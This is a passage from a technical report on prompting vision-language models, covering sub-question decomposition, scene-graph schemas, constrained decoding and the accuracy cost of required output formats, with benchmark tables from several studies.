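| Qwen-VL-Chat | 32.10 | 27.15 | 26.49 |
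| LLaVA-1.5 | 42.19 | 37.33 | 44.17 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 47.52 | 36.65 | 43.30 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-5 | 82.41 | 73.42 | 78.01 |
| GPT-4V | 97.40 | 75.36 | 84.57 |

In the last row, GPT-4V scored its own sub-questions. Human reviewers largely agreed with its scores, but they checked only sub-questions from MiniGPT-v2. Current models presumably write better sub-questions than any of these models, although relevance was the weakest point even for GPT-4V.

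Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the four open models could identify which questions needed splitting. They showed each model 200 simple and 200 complex questions and asked whether it could answer each one directly. Three models were right 46.8% to 49.3% of the time, no better than chance, and InternVL was right 58.3% of the time.

Fine-tuning greatly improved the sub-questions of the three weaker models. Half of the 400 training examples were complex questions with good sub-questions, and half were simple questions with direct answers. The models got better at choosing when to split a question only when the examples also included the question of whether the model could answer directly. With an added penalty for wrong choices, the four models then chose correctly between 61.8% and 75.0% of the time. Their answers also became more accurate. For example, InternVL's accuracy on A-OKVQA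 rose from 80.7% to 83.7%.

Writing a good sub-question is evidently a different skill from detecting when one is needed. The instruction "split the question if necessary" depends on the second skill, which a user should test on a given model before relying on it.

### A model trained to question itself

Fine-tuning of this kind needs examples written or edited by people. Amjith (2026) tried to do without them in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, using reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, generated several responses to each training question, and training made the rewarded responses more likely. A response was rewarded only if its final answer was correct and it contained at least one sub-question with an answer.

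On 500 A-OKVQA questions, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 52.2% after the model was trained to use sub-questions. The trained model correctly answered 69 questions that the original had missed, but missed 42 that the original had answered correctly. Most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning rather than the sub-questions, because a copy trained the same way to answer directly reached 51.6%, a difference of three questions. Amjith didn't report the original model's accuracy with the sub-question prompt, so the study doesn't show how much the prompt alone would help.

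Compared with the original model, the trained one did better on counting (by 50%) and identifying materials (33%), but worse on colour (37.5%), activities (16.7%) and spatial relations (13.3%). The counting result is the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found for step-by-step prompting. All these figures are uncertain because the study doesn't report the number of questions of each type, so a loss of 37.5% could be three questions out of eight. Some of the losses also came from scoring, because the model got no credit when it named the right thing in a sub-answer but used a different word in its final answer.

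The clearest evidence against needless splitting comes from CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The original model answered 97.4% of these correctly. After being trained on A-OKVQA to write sub-questions, it scored 81.0% when the prompt asked for them and 97.6% when it asked for a direct answer. The model could still recognize the shapes, so writing sub-questions must have caused the loss. A question such as "What color is the large metallic sphere?" cannot be usefully split. Training on CLEVR itself reduced the loss to 1.4 points, so training on similar questions can remove most of the harm, but the sub-questions still did not help.

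The sub-questions often paraphrased the main question. For "What sport is being played?", the model might generate "What activity are the people doing?" and "What game is this?" These require the same judgement as the original, and a wrong answer to either can lead to a wrong answer to the main question. The reward probably encouraged paraphrasing, because it counted any sub-question, helpful or not.

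### The arithmetic of chained judgements

Errors build up over a chain of sub-questions as they do over the statements in a rationale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels the cup, labels the laptop, and then judges which one is farther away. Each label is right 95% of the time and the relation 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three judgements are right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.77

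of cases. A direct answer with an accuracy of 0.80 would be better. If a clearer sub-question raised the accuracy of the relation to 92%, the product would be 0.83 and splitting would win. The two break even when the relation is right about 89% of the time. It has to be nine points more accurate than the direct answer just to make up for errors in the labels.

Errors in the three judgements are rarely independent. A blurred photograph, for example, makes all three harder, so errors tend to fall on the same images. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, all three judgements would be right in 85% of cases. If no two errors fell on the same image, all three would be right in 100 − 5 − 5 − 15 = 75% of cases. The direct answer's 80% lies between these limits, so the accuracy of the separate parts isn't enough to determine which method is better.

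The product also counts every chain with an error as a wrong answer, though some of these chains end in the right one. In a yes/no question, two errors can cancel, as when the model mistakes the laptop and the cup for each other and then reverses their depth. With a 5% chance of the swap and a 15% chance of the reversal, this happens in 0.05 × 0.15, or less than 1%, of cases. More often, an error does no harm, as when the model labels the cup a bowl but still places it behind the laptop. If half of the chains with an error ended in the right answer, accuracy would be 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.88, well above that of the direct answer.

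The chart experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the same effect with real models. Here the chain has two parts, reading both values and then solving the problem, and the product column multiplies their separate accuracies:

| Model | Reading (%) | Solving (%) | Product (%) | Actual chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 87.7 | 90.6 |
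| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 75.7 | 82.1 |

The chain's actual accuracy exceeded the product every time, by 2.6 to 8.5 points. For every model except Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the chain answered correctly more often than the model read both values correctly, so some wrong readings must have led to right answers. This makes sense because a third of the questions asked how two values compared, and reading 54 instead of 52 rarely changes which value is larger.

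### Where to split and where to stop

The product is still useful as a quick warning against long chains. Before using a split on many images, a user can test it as follows:

1. **Write down the parts and delete any that restate the question.** "Which object is farther from the camera?" is the cup question again. "Does the laptop hide part of the cup?" asks for something else, and the answer is visible in the flat picture.
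2. **Try each remaining part on a few dozen images with known answers.** Keep the split only if the model is clearly better at every part than at the whole question. It may not be. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, tested whether models could verify a detail such as a sofa in a short sentence and in a full caption. Models that write text, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, lost relatively little accuracy with the full caption, so checking its details one by one would gain little.
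3. **Run the whole chain on the same images and compare its final answers with direct ones.** Count the corrected and the spoiled answers separately. If splitting spoils many right answers, use it only where the model is unsure or where the two methods disagree.
4. **Split a part further only if it passes the same test.** A part that the model can answer at a glance needs no sub-questions of its own. If the only way to divide a part is to ask it again in other words, it is already as small as it can usefully be.

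## Choosing fields for objects and relations

A schema is a set of sub-questions fixed in advance. The field "relation", with the allowed values "in front of", "behind" and "same depth", serves the same purpose as the question "Where is the cup relative to the laptop?", but a program can read the reply, and the reply has the same form for every image. This helps when processing thousands of photographs. However, the designer has to foresee everything the model may need to write. The four-field form used earlier for the desk, for example, has no place for a second cup or a mirror, which a model writing freely could mention.

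### Naming the objects

If there is a white cup and a blue cup on the desk, the value "cup" fits both, so it doesn't identify which one is "behind" the laptop, either for the model or for a person checking the output. Everyday photographs often have this problem. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about realistic scenes. Its images contain 21 objects on average, about 12 of them partly hidden, and 56% of the questions depend on picking out an object by its colour, pattern or some other detail.

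The usual remedy is to give each object an identifier and a short description, such as "cup_1" and "white cup near the lamp". The identifier keeps later fields short, but the description is needed to show which cup in the picture is "cup_1". *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) applies the same principle when extracting a graph from reasoning a model has already written. The method replaces relation words with terms from a standard list but keeps the wording that distinguishes similar objects.

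The form should include every object the question mentions, even one that only helps to locate another, such as the lamp in "Is the cup next to the lamp behind the laptop?" Listing the whole scene is rarely worth it. With 21 objects there are 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs, and at ten tokens per relation a complete list would take 2,100 tokens, more than many models use for the image itself. Most of those relations would be irrelevant to the question, and some would be false. A full scene graph makes more sense when there will be many questions about the same image, or when the questions aren't known yet.

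### Relations and their allowed values

The form should show the direction of each relation. If it contains only "cup", "laptop" and "behind", it could mean that the cup is behind the laptop or the reverse. Calling the two slots "subject" and "object", and stating in the prompt that the subject is behind the object, makes the direction clear. The direction should also match the question, because models often make mistakes when they have to reverse a relation. In the small open models that Zhang tested, a true written relation led to a wrong conclusion on 29.5% of questions that asked for its converse, but on only 2.4% of those that restated it. For the same reason, the form should ask for each relation only once, since a program can work out from "the cup is behind the laptop" that the laptop is in front of the cup.

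Some phrases describe two relations at once. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* splits the statement that a lamp is "to the right front of" a vase into two entries, one for right and one for closer. A single field with the options "left of", "right of", "in front of" and "behind" would force the model to omit one of the two relations, so separate fields for the horizontal relation and depth are better.

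Each allowed value should have only one meaning. "On top of" is a poor choice for pictures of overlapping shapes, since it can mean that one shape covers the other or that it sits higher up. Zhang had to count such ambiguous cases separately when classifying models' written relations. Zhang also had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, read the rationales and fill in a single field for the shape in front. The allowed values were the two shape names, "none" for a text that made no such claim and "unclear" for one that contradicted itself. The prompt explained how to treat negations, hedges and pronouns. On the rationales of six closed models, the two models gave different answers for 1 of 9,782 texts. They read text without images, so the result shows only that well-defined values can be applied consistently.

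A form for images similarly needs an option for objects that are not visible. When Zhang gave the six closed models a plain grey picture and a yes/no question about which of two shapes was in front, five of them wrote in at least 99.3% of their replies that the shapes were absent. They then answered "no", because yes and no were the only options. Anyone who kept only the answers would have taken this for a judgement about depth. A "not visible" value would have recorded that the shapes were absent. This value is worth separating from "uncertain", which is for objects that are visible but hard to compare.

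Offering a value such as "uncertain" doesn't ensure that a model uses it properly. In the grey-image test by Kancheti and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "Cannot determine from the image" less than half the time when it reasoned in steps. A model could also make the opposite mistake and write "uncertain" whenever a question is difficult. Checking for either problem requires counting how often the value appears on images where the answer is known.

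For the question "Is the white cup to the right of the laptop and behind it?", these choices give a form like this:

```
{
  "objects": [
    {"id": "cup_1", "description": "white cup near the lamp", "visibility": "partly hidden"},
    {"id": "laptop_1", "description": "open laptop", "visibility": "fully visible"}
  ],
  "relations": [
    {"subject": "cup_1", "object": "laptop_1", "horizontal": "right of", "depth": "behind"}
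  ],
  "answer": "Yes"
}
```

The prompt would list the allowed values of "visibility", "horizontal" and "depth", and would again define "behind" as farther from the camera. The blue cup is missing because it isn't needed to answer the question.

### Compositional Chain-of-Thought

The best-known prompt of this kind comes from *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on models far weaker than current ones. The prompt was meant to correct the tendency of vision-language models to treat an image as a "bag of objects", where a model recognises a dog and a cat but confuses which is chasing which.

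Their method uses two calls. In the first, the model receives the image I, the question q and an instruction S to write a scene graph in JSON that contains the relevant objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. It replies with a graph G:

G = M(I, q, S)

In the second call, the model receives the image again, followed by the graph, a linking sentence C, the question and an instruction E about the form of the answer:

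a = M(I, G, C, q, E)

The linking sentence is "Use the image and scene graph as context and answer the following question:". For multiple-choice questions, E is an instruction to answer with the letter of the option. The first call includes the question because a graph written from the image alone might be full of irrelevant detail.

Mitra and colleagues compared this with a direct answer and with ordinary step-by-step prompting, which also used two calls. SEED-Bench and MMBench are broad collections of multiple-choice questions. Winoground has 400 sets of two images and two similar captions, such as a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog, and its group score requires the model to match both pairs. Each cell gives the scores for direct answering, free-text steps and the scene graph, in that order:

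| Model | SEED-Bench images (%) | MMBench (%) | Winoground, group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 48.2 / 37.6 / 56.9 | 36.0 / 25.3 / 40.3 | 4.5 / 6.0 / 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.2 / 66.7 / 69.7 | 67.0 / 66.0 / 70.7 | 17.3 / 19.8 / 22.3 |
| Sphinx | 71.6 / 70.3 / 74.2 | 65.9 / 65.5 / 68.3 | 16.3 / 21.5 / 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 / 72.5 / 74.0 | 75.5 / 74.8 / 76.3 | 33.5 / 41.0 / 43.3 |

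The graph did best in every comparison, while free-text steps did worse than a direct answer in seven of the eight comparisons on SEED-Bench and MMBench. On Winoground, though, most of the benefit came from writing any intermediate text. GPT-4V gained 7.5 points with free text and 9.8 with the graph, a difference of about nine of the 400 sets. The Winoground group scores also depended partly on GPT-4, because the tested models could take only one image at a time. Each model wrote about the images separately, and GPT-4 inferred the model's answer from these texts.

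### What the graph contributed

Mitra and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using LLaVA-1.5-13B on seven types of SEED-Bench question. They left out the counting and text-reading questions, where the graph had lowered this model's accuracy by 2.0 and 1.2 points.

| Version | All seven types (%) | Spatial relations only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 69.9 | 51.5 |
| Scene graph of up to 256 tokens | 72.1 | 54.5 |
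| Graph of up to 128 tokens | 71.9 | 55.4 |
| Graph of up to 1,024 tokens | 71.5 | 54.0 |
| Graph with bounding boxes | 70.5 | 54.5 |
| Caption instead of a graph | 70.7 | 55.3 |
| Graph without objects | 71.4 | 52.3 |
| Graph without attributes | 70.7 | 52.5 |
| Graph without relationships | 71.1 | 52.8 |

The length of the graph made almost no difference, so describing more of the scene did not help. An ordinary caption scored 1.4 points lower than a graph overall but slightly higher on questions about spatial relations, for which a graph seems best suited. Leaving out the relationships lowered scores on these questions no more than leaving out the objects or the attributes. The method may therefore have worked by making the model write down relevant details, with no special benefit from listing relations.

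Bounding boxes, which give the coordinates of a rectangle around each object, lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points and left accuracy on spatial relations unchanged. A box can still help tell two cups apart or let a program check which is farther left. It doesn't show which is farther away, and a model that writes inaccurate coordinates adds false statements to its own context. Boxes are best included only when someone will use them.

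The effect of JSON is harder to establish because the published figures disagree. The paper's text gives a loss of 2.0 points without JSON, while the average in its table implies 4.0. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on questions about spatial relations and by 0.6 to 1.3 points on each of the other six question types. The overall loss can't be as high as 2.0 unless more than half the questions were about spatial relations, so it was probably a little over one point. This small benefit was measured on a single older model, and requiring a format can also lower accuracy.

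Two other tests had clearer results. When the researchers gave the model a random scene graph unrelated to the question, it did worse than with a proper graph on six of the seven types, by up to 4.6 points. On spatial relations it fell to 50.2%, below its direct answers, so the graph format alone doesn't improve the model's answers. When they hid the image in the second call, accuracy dropped to 46.0% because the graph had left out much of what the questions needed. This is a good reason to keep the image attached when the fields describe a photograph, although two written numbers could replace the image in the chart questions of Wang and colleagues.

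The graph didn't always improve accuracy. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 66.1% with the graph and 66.3% without it. Accuracy also fell by 0.8 points on GQA and 0.6 points on VL-Checklist, two benchmarks about objects, attributes and relations. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen many of those images in training and so had less to gain. If so, the benefit depends on how familiar the images are to the model, which a user usually can't know.

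### A direct test of a "front" field

The experiments with scene graphs measured only the final answers. Zhang also checked whether a field was correct. Seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters filled in a JSON record before choosing an answer. The record named the two objects, gave a bounding box for each, and then stated which object was occluded (partly covered) and which was in front. Between 97% and 100% of the models' outputs were valid JSON.

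Zhang used two sets of computer-drawn pictures of overlapping shapes. In Synthetic Depth, the front shape is always the larger one, so a model can get the right answer from size alone. The "occlusion twins" are pairs of pictures with opposite depth orders, in which the front shape is never the larger one. Guessing would score 50% on either set. The second and third columns give accuracy with direct answers, free-text steps and fields, in that order. The last column shows how often the "front" field was correct on the twins and on Synthetic Depth:

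| Model | Twins (%) | Synthetic Depth (%) | "Front" field correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.5 / 52.0 / 52.2 | 84.8 / 57.4 / 71.6 | 49.6 / 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0 / 57.6 / 59.2 | 77.6 / 66.4 / 79.6 | 60.0 / 56.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.4 / 66.6 / 69.2 | 90.2 / 63.4 / 83.0 | 59.9 / 75.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 63.4 / 58.6 / 51.0 | 63.4 / 59.6 / 62.8 | 56.2 / 61.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2 / 73.6 / 85.0 | 89.6 / 75.4 / 92.0 | 72.6 / 56.1 |
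| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.1 / 78.6 / 66.1 | 77.8 / 60.4 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 75.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.6 / 64.1 / 61.6 | 56.0 / 59.6 / 56.0 | 59.8 / 55.9 |

On Synthetic Depth, five models scored 13.2 to 19.6 points higher with fields than with free text. But this mostly made up for the harm free text had done. Compared with direct answers, fields helped only Molmo-7B-D and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by about two points, and every other model did about as well or better with direct answers.

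Results on the twins, the harder test, are mixed. Three models whose direct answers were not much better than guessing gained 5 to 6 points from the fields. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was right 81.1% of the time when answering directly, lost 15 points. Replacing the fields with neutral filler text did not change this model's ability to tell the twins apart, so the length of the JSON did not cause the drop.

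The "front" field was correct on only 49.6% to 72.6% of the twins. The models seem to have filled it in largely by height, favoring the lower shape. The upper shape is in front in half of these pictures, but the field named it only 19.9% to 45.9% of the time. In many photographs, things near the camera do tend to appear lower in the frame, so the field may do better on a real desk than on the twins, though it would still fail for a cup on a shelf. Free-text steps weakened this shortcut in all 13 open models that Zhang examined, which may explain why some of them did better on the twins with free text than with fields.

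The design of the form may have contributed. When two shapes overlap, the occluded one is the one behind, so "which is occluded" and "which is in front" require the same judgement. The form therefore repeated the hard question without breaking it up. The bounding boxes may have made matters worse by putting each shape's height into the text, although Zhang didn't test a version without them. A field such as "whose outline is complete?" would concern something visible in the flat picture. That might lead a model to use the overlap instead of height, but this is a guess until someone tests it.

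A correct answer could also follow a wrong field. On Synthetic Depth, Molmo-7B-D answered 92.0% of the questions correctly, but its "front" field was right only 56.1% of the time, so at least a third of its responses paired a correct answer with a wrong field. A program that derived the answer from the field would have been right only about 56% of the time. A valid form with a correct answer therefore isn't evidence that the fields are correct. Anyone who plans to use the fields themselves, for example to build a database of where objects are, has to check them against images with known relations.

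Zhang didn't test this form on the frontier closed models. When those models described relations in free text, they were about as accurate as when they answered directly, so they might well fill in a "front" field more accurately than the small open models did.

### Spreading the fields over several agents

A form with many fields can be divided among several model calls. Wasi and colleagues tried this with SpatioXolver, a system built on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a closed model from 2025. One agent separates the objects, another extracts their attributes, another maps the relations between them, and another tracks transformations such as rotation. The system combines the results into one structured description and answers from that.

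The effect depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Question type | Answer format | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | multiple choice | +8 |
| Orientation | open-ended | +36 |
| Spatial navigation | open-ended | −12 |
| Depth and occlusion | open-ended | −24 |

Wasi and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning reinforces mistakes when the model perceives depth or occlusion poorly. A later agent that receives the mistaken description "the cup is in front of the laptop" has little basis for correcting it. This explanation fits both the losses and the results for the "front" field. The gain on orientation is less clearly due to the structured description, because orientation was the only category in which ordinary step-by-step prompting consistently helped the models in their study.

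The sizes of these changes may be imprecise, because all four are multiples of four points, which suggests only 25 questions per category. With that few questions, the loss on navigation comes from three questions and the gain on open-ended orientation from nine. Chance could easily explain the loss but would be unlikely to explain the gain.

### Prompting or training

A prompt can only use what the model already does well. The alternative is to train the model to fill in scene graphs better, but examples are limited because people have to label the objects and relations by hand. Mitra and colleagues note that Visual Genome, a well-known collection, has only about 100,000 images with scene graphs, and that training on them can make a model forget other things it had learned.

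They compared their prompt with SGVL, an earlier model fine-tuned on annotated scene graphs. SGVL had a Winoground group score of 23.3%, close to the 22.3% of LLaVA-1.5-13B with the scene-graph prompt and well below GPT-4V's 43.3%. This isn't a fair comparison of prompting and training, because the underlying models differ so much. GPT-4V was already ahead of SGVL without any graph, at 33.5%. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on graphs and another on answers alone, then give both the same questions. The second copy matters because training to answer directly brought almost the entire gain in Amjith's study of sub-questions.

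Fine-tuning on answers alone also has limits. Wasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 560 of their questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, but its open-ended accuracy rose by only about one point, and fell by four points on questions about size and scale. Even the multiple-choice gain is doubtful, because the same model scored 41.4% on the full benchmark in the main experiment without any training. The low starting point therefore probably reflects a difference in how the researchers ran the two tests. If so, the model may have learned to handle the answer format rather than to identify where things are.

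## What a required output format costs

The forms in the last section did two things at once: they told the model what to write down, and they required JSON. A prompt can ask for the same judgements without JSON:

> First write one sentence saying where the cup is relative to the laptop. Then end with a line that reads "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

If a JSON prompt that asks for the same two things scores lower, the format is responsible. The format cost is the difference:

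format cost = accuracy with free text − accuracy with the required format

A positive value is a loss. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses the same definition and calls it the format tax.

### Blocking the wrong tokens

A prompt can request a format, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding enforces it. Before the model picks each token, software works out which tokens the format allows next, blocks all the others and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In the notation used earlier, with v for the visual tokens,

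P_C(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v) = P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v) · 1[tᵢ is allowed] / Zᵢ

The factor 1[…] is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and Zᵢ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model has just written `"relation": "` and the allowed values are "in front of", "behind" and "same depth". Suppose also that it gives 50% to "behind", 30% to "in" and 20% to "next", as in "next to". The software blocks "next", which leaves a total probability Zᵢ of 0.8. Dividing by Zᵢ raises "behind" to 62.5% and "in" to 37.5%.

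Restricting a field to a fixed list of answers can go wrong, because the software checks only whether the next token is allowed, not how the model would have continued. Suppose the model gives "in" a probability of 30%, perhaps because it would have written "in the background". The software allows "in" as the start of "in front of", then blocks "the", so the field ends up with "in front of", the opposite of what the model would have written.

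Companies that sell access to closed models offer two levels of this enforcement. In JSON mode they promise only valid JSON, while a schema mode also fixes the fields. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide recommends the schema mode wherever it is available.

### The first measurements and their critics

The debate over whether a required format lowers accuracy goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. It compared free text with three alternatives: requesting a format in the prompt, using JSON mode, and converting a free-text answer with a second request. On arithmetic, letter puzzles and object tracking, accuracy usually fell as the format became stricter, but converting the answer afterwards hardly lowered it. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode did about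 as well as free text and sometimes better.

Field order and unreadable output caused some of the largest losses. On a puzzle that required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it gave its answer before any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on arithmetic when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema, but the scoring software couldn't read about 60% of its JSON replies. Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the letter puzzle even though almost all of its JSON was readable, so unreadable replies can't explain every loss.

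In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected to both the prompts and the parsing used by Tam and colleagues. Kurt wrote for .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has an interest in the result. The free-text prompts described the expected reply in detail, while a JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle said only "You must use the tool", without naming the tool, the fields or even JSON. Tam and colleagues had also used another language model to find the final answer in each reply. Kurt scored one set of Llama 3 8B's recorded free-text replies in three ways, and the score was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model and 61% with a set of looser patterns. Because the choice of parser can change the score by 26 points, a drop of ten or twenty points is weak evidence that the required format reduced accuracy.

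Kurt then wrote better prompts and ran the three reasoning tasks again with Llama 3 8B. Structured output scored one to four points higher on each. For the letter puzzle, however, the prompt asked for JSON in both conditions, and the model scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. This suggests that constrained decoding did no harm, but it can't show how asking for JSON affects accuracy.

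### The request costs more than the enforcement

Lee and colleagues measured the two separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the open models, they made 144 comparisons with free text on the three reasoning tasks, with and without constrained decoding. The difference was statistically significant on a paired test in 76 comparisons, and the required format did worse than free text in 72 of those.

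The table shows the average change in points relative to free text across the three reasoning tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the last column covers only JSON.

| Model | Free text (%) | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
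| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the open models, most of the accuracy loss occurred when the prompt only requested a format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. Most of the loss remained when the model was shown the schema or worked examples, so better prompts of the kind Kurt recommends are probably not a complete fix.

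The three newer closed models scored no lower when the prompt requested a format. They are small, fast members of their families, so the result doesn't depend on size, but nobody outside the companies knows what made them robust. The robustness can also be limited to certain formats. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well but lost 59 points on mathematics with enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

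Open models probably lose accuracy partly because a required format makes them write less. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question. Right answers most often became wrong when the formatted reply was much shorter or much longer than the free-text one. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that accuracy fell most consistently in mathematics.

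### Long forms and forced function calls

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on the model's spare capacity. The main test compared three prompts on 100 hard competition problems. The first asked for ordinary steps, the second required a long JSON form with fields including problem type, potential pitfalls and an alternative method, and the third asked for the same details in prose.

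| Model | Ordinary steps (%) | Long list in prose (%) | Long form in JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The drop caused by the format is the difference between the last two columns, because those prompts ask for the same content. It is about 28 points for Haiku and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models also lost eight or nine points from having to write a lot that the problem didn't need.

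Haiku's score fell mostly because of the 2,048-token limit on replies, which 49% of its JSON replies hit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped, so writing in JSON does seem to have interfered with that model's mathematics.

Lee and colleagues found no such loss for the same Haiku model, probably because their form had only a reasoning field and an answer field. When Fan tried a form like that, even the weaker models lost little or no accuracy. Haiku scored 90.3%, against 86.0% with ordinary steps in the same batch, and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, against 59.0%.

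It is less certain that strong models can fill in a long form without losing accuracy. When Fan later repeated the long-form test with Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63% instead of about 93%. Fan attributes this to changes in the company's service, which is possible but hard to check. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, a net loss of seven out of 133, which could be due to chance.

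The worst results came from interfaces that left no room for reasoning. Developers often get structured output through function calling, in which the model fills in the inputs of a program's function. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, it wrote only the inputs, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. GPT-4o scored 17% when the form had only an answer field and 59% when it also had a reasoning field. Because losses like these come from missing reasoning steps, they provide little evidence about the effect of JSON itself.

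### Reasoning first, formatting second

If models lose accuracy because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues let the open models answer in free text, then asked them to format the answer in a second call. Compared with formatting in one pass, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Letting the model think in a separate block before writing the formatted reply was riskier, raising accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowering it in 11.

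On the science questions, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher after the second pass than with free text alone. Copying an answer into a form shouldn't improve it, so either the models changed some answers while copying, or the scoring software had trouble reading some of the free text.

Fan asked for the solution in free text and then the JSON, all in one reply. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary step-by-step prompting, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. The delay may not explain all of this recovery, because the delayed form had three main fields and the original had many more.

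Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a format can even help once the reasoning is finished. They tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, turning constrained decoding on or off for the final answer while keeping the prompt and reasoning the same. On the letter puzzle, constrained decoding raised Qwen3.5-9B from 89.6% to 91.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 67.3% to 68.9%. Most of the benefit came from ruling out impossible answers, such as those that weren't exactly four letters long. In a one-call version, the model reasons freely and constrained decoding switches on only when the model is about to stop, which adds fewer than 15 tokens.

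They also prove that enforcement can't lower accuracy if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the format allows the correct answer. Blocking other tokens divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by some Zᵢ that is at most 1, so the probability of the whole answer can't fall. In the desk example, the probability of "behind" rose from 50% to 62.5%.

The result depends on counting a correct answer in the wrong wording as an error. A person reading the replies would have accepted "in the background" as well as "behind", and so would have counted 80% of the free-text replies as correct, compared with 62.5% with enforcement. The proof is therefore most useful when a program will read the output, since a program would have rejected "in the background".

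### Why the answer field goes last

Because the model writes from left to right, putting an "answer" field first makes it answer directly, before it writes any reasoning. The fields after it can only justify that answer, and when the answer is wrong, the justification tends to be wrong too.

When a model gives its answer before its reasoning, correct reasoning can come too late to change the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Given a short prompt with an instruction to work through the situation first, the model always said to drive, since the car has to be there. Given a long prompt that also had an instruction to lead with specifics, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly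 explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The test covered only one question, and the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways.

Software can also change the order of the fields without warning. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, repeated the three reasoning tests of Tam and colleagues with Gemini 1.5 Flash and at first found losses of more than ten points with an enforced schema. Google's software was sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". After Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution", the enforced schema came within about two points of free text on arithmetic and the letter puzzle, but on object tracking it still scored 86.2%, against 97.2% for free text. A newer version of the software seems to have fixed the sorting.

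The four-field form from the beginning of this report would have had the same problem, because "answer" comes before "object_a" in the alphabet. Here is a bad schema for the cup and the laptop, with the allowed values after each field name:

```
answer:       "Yes" or "No"
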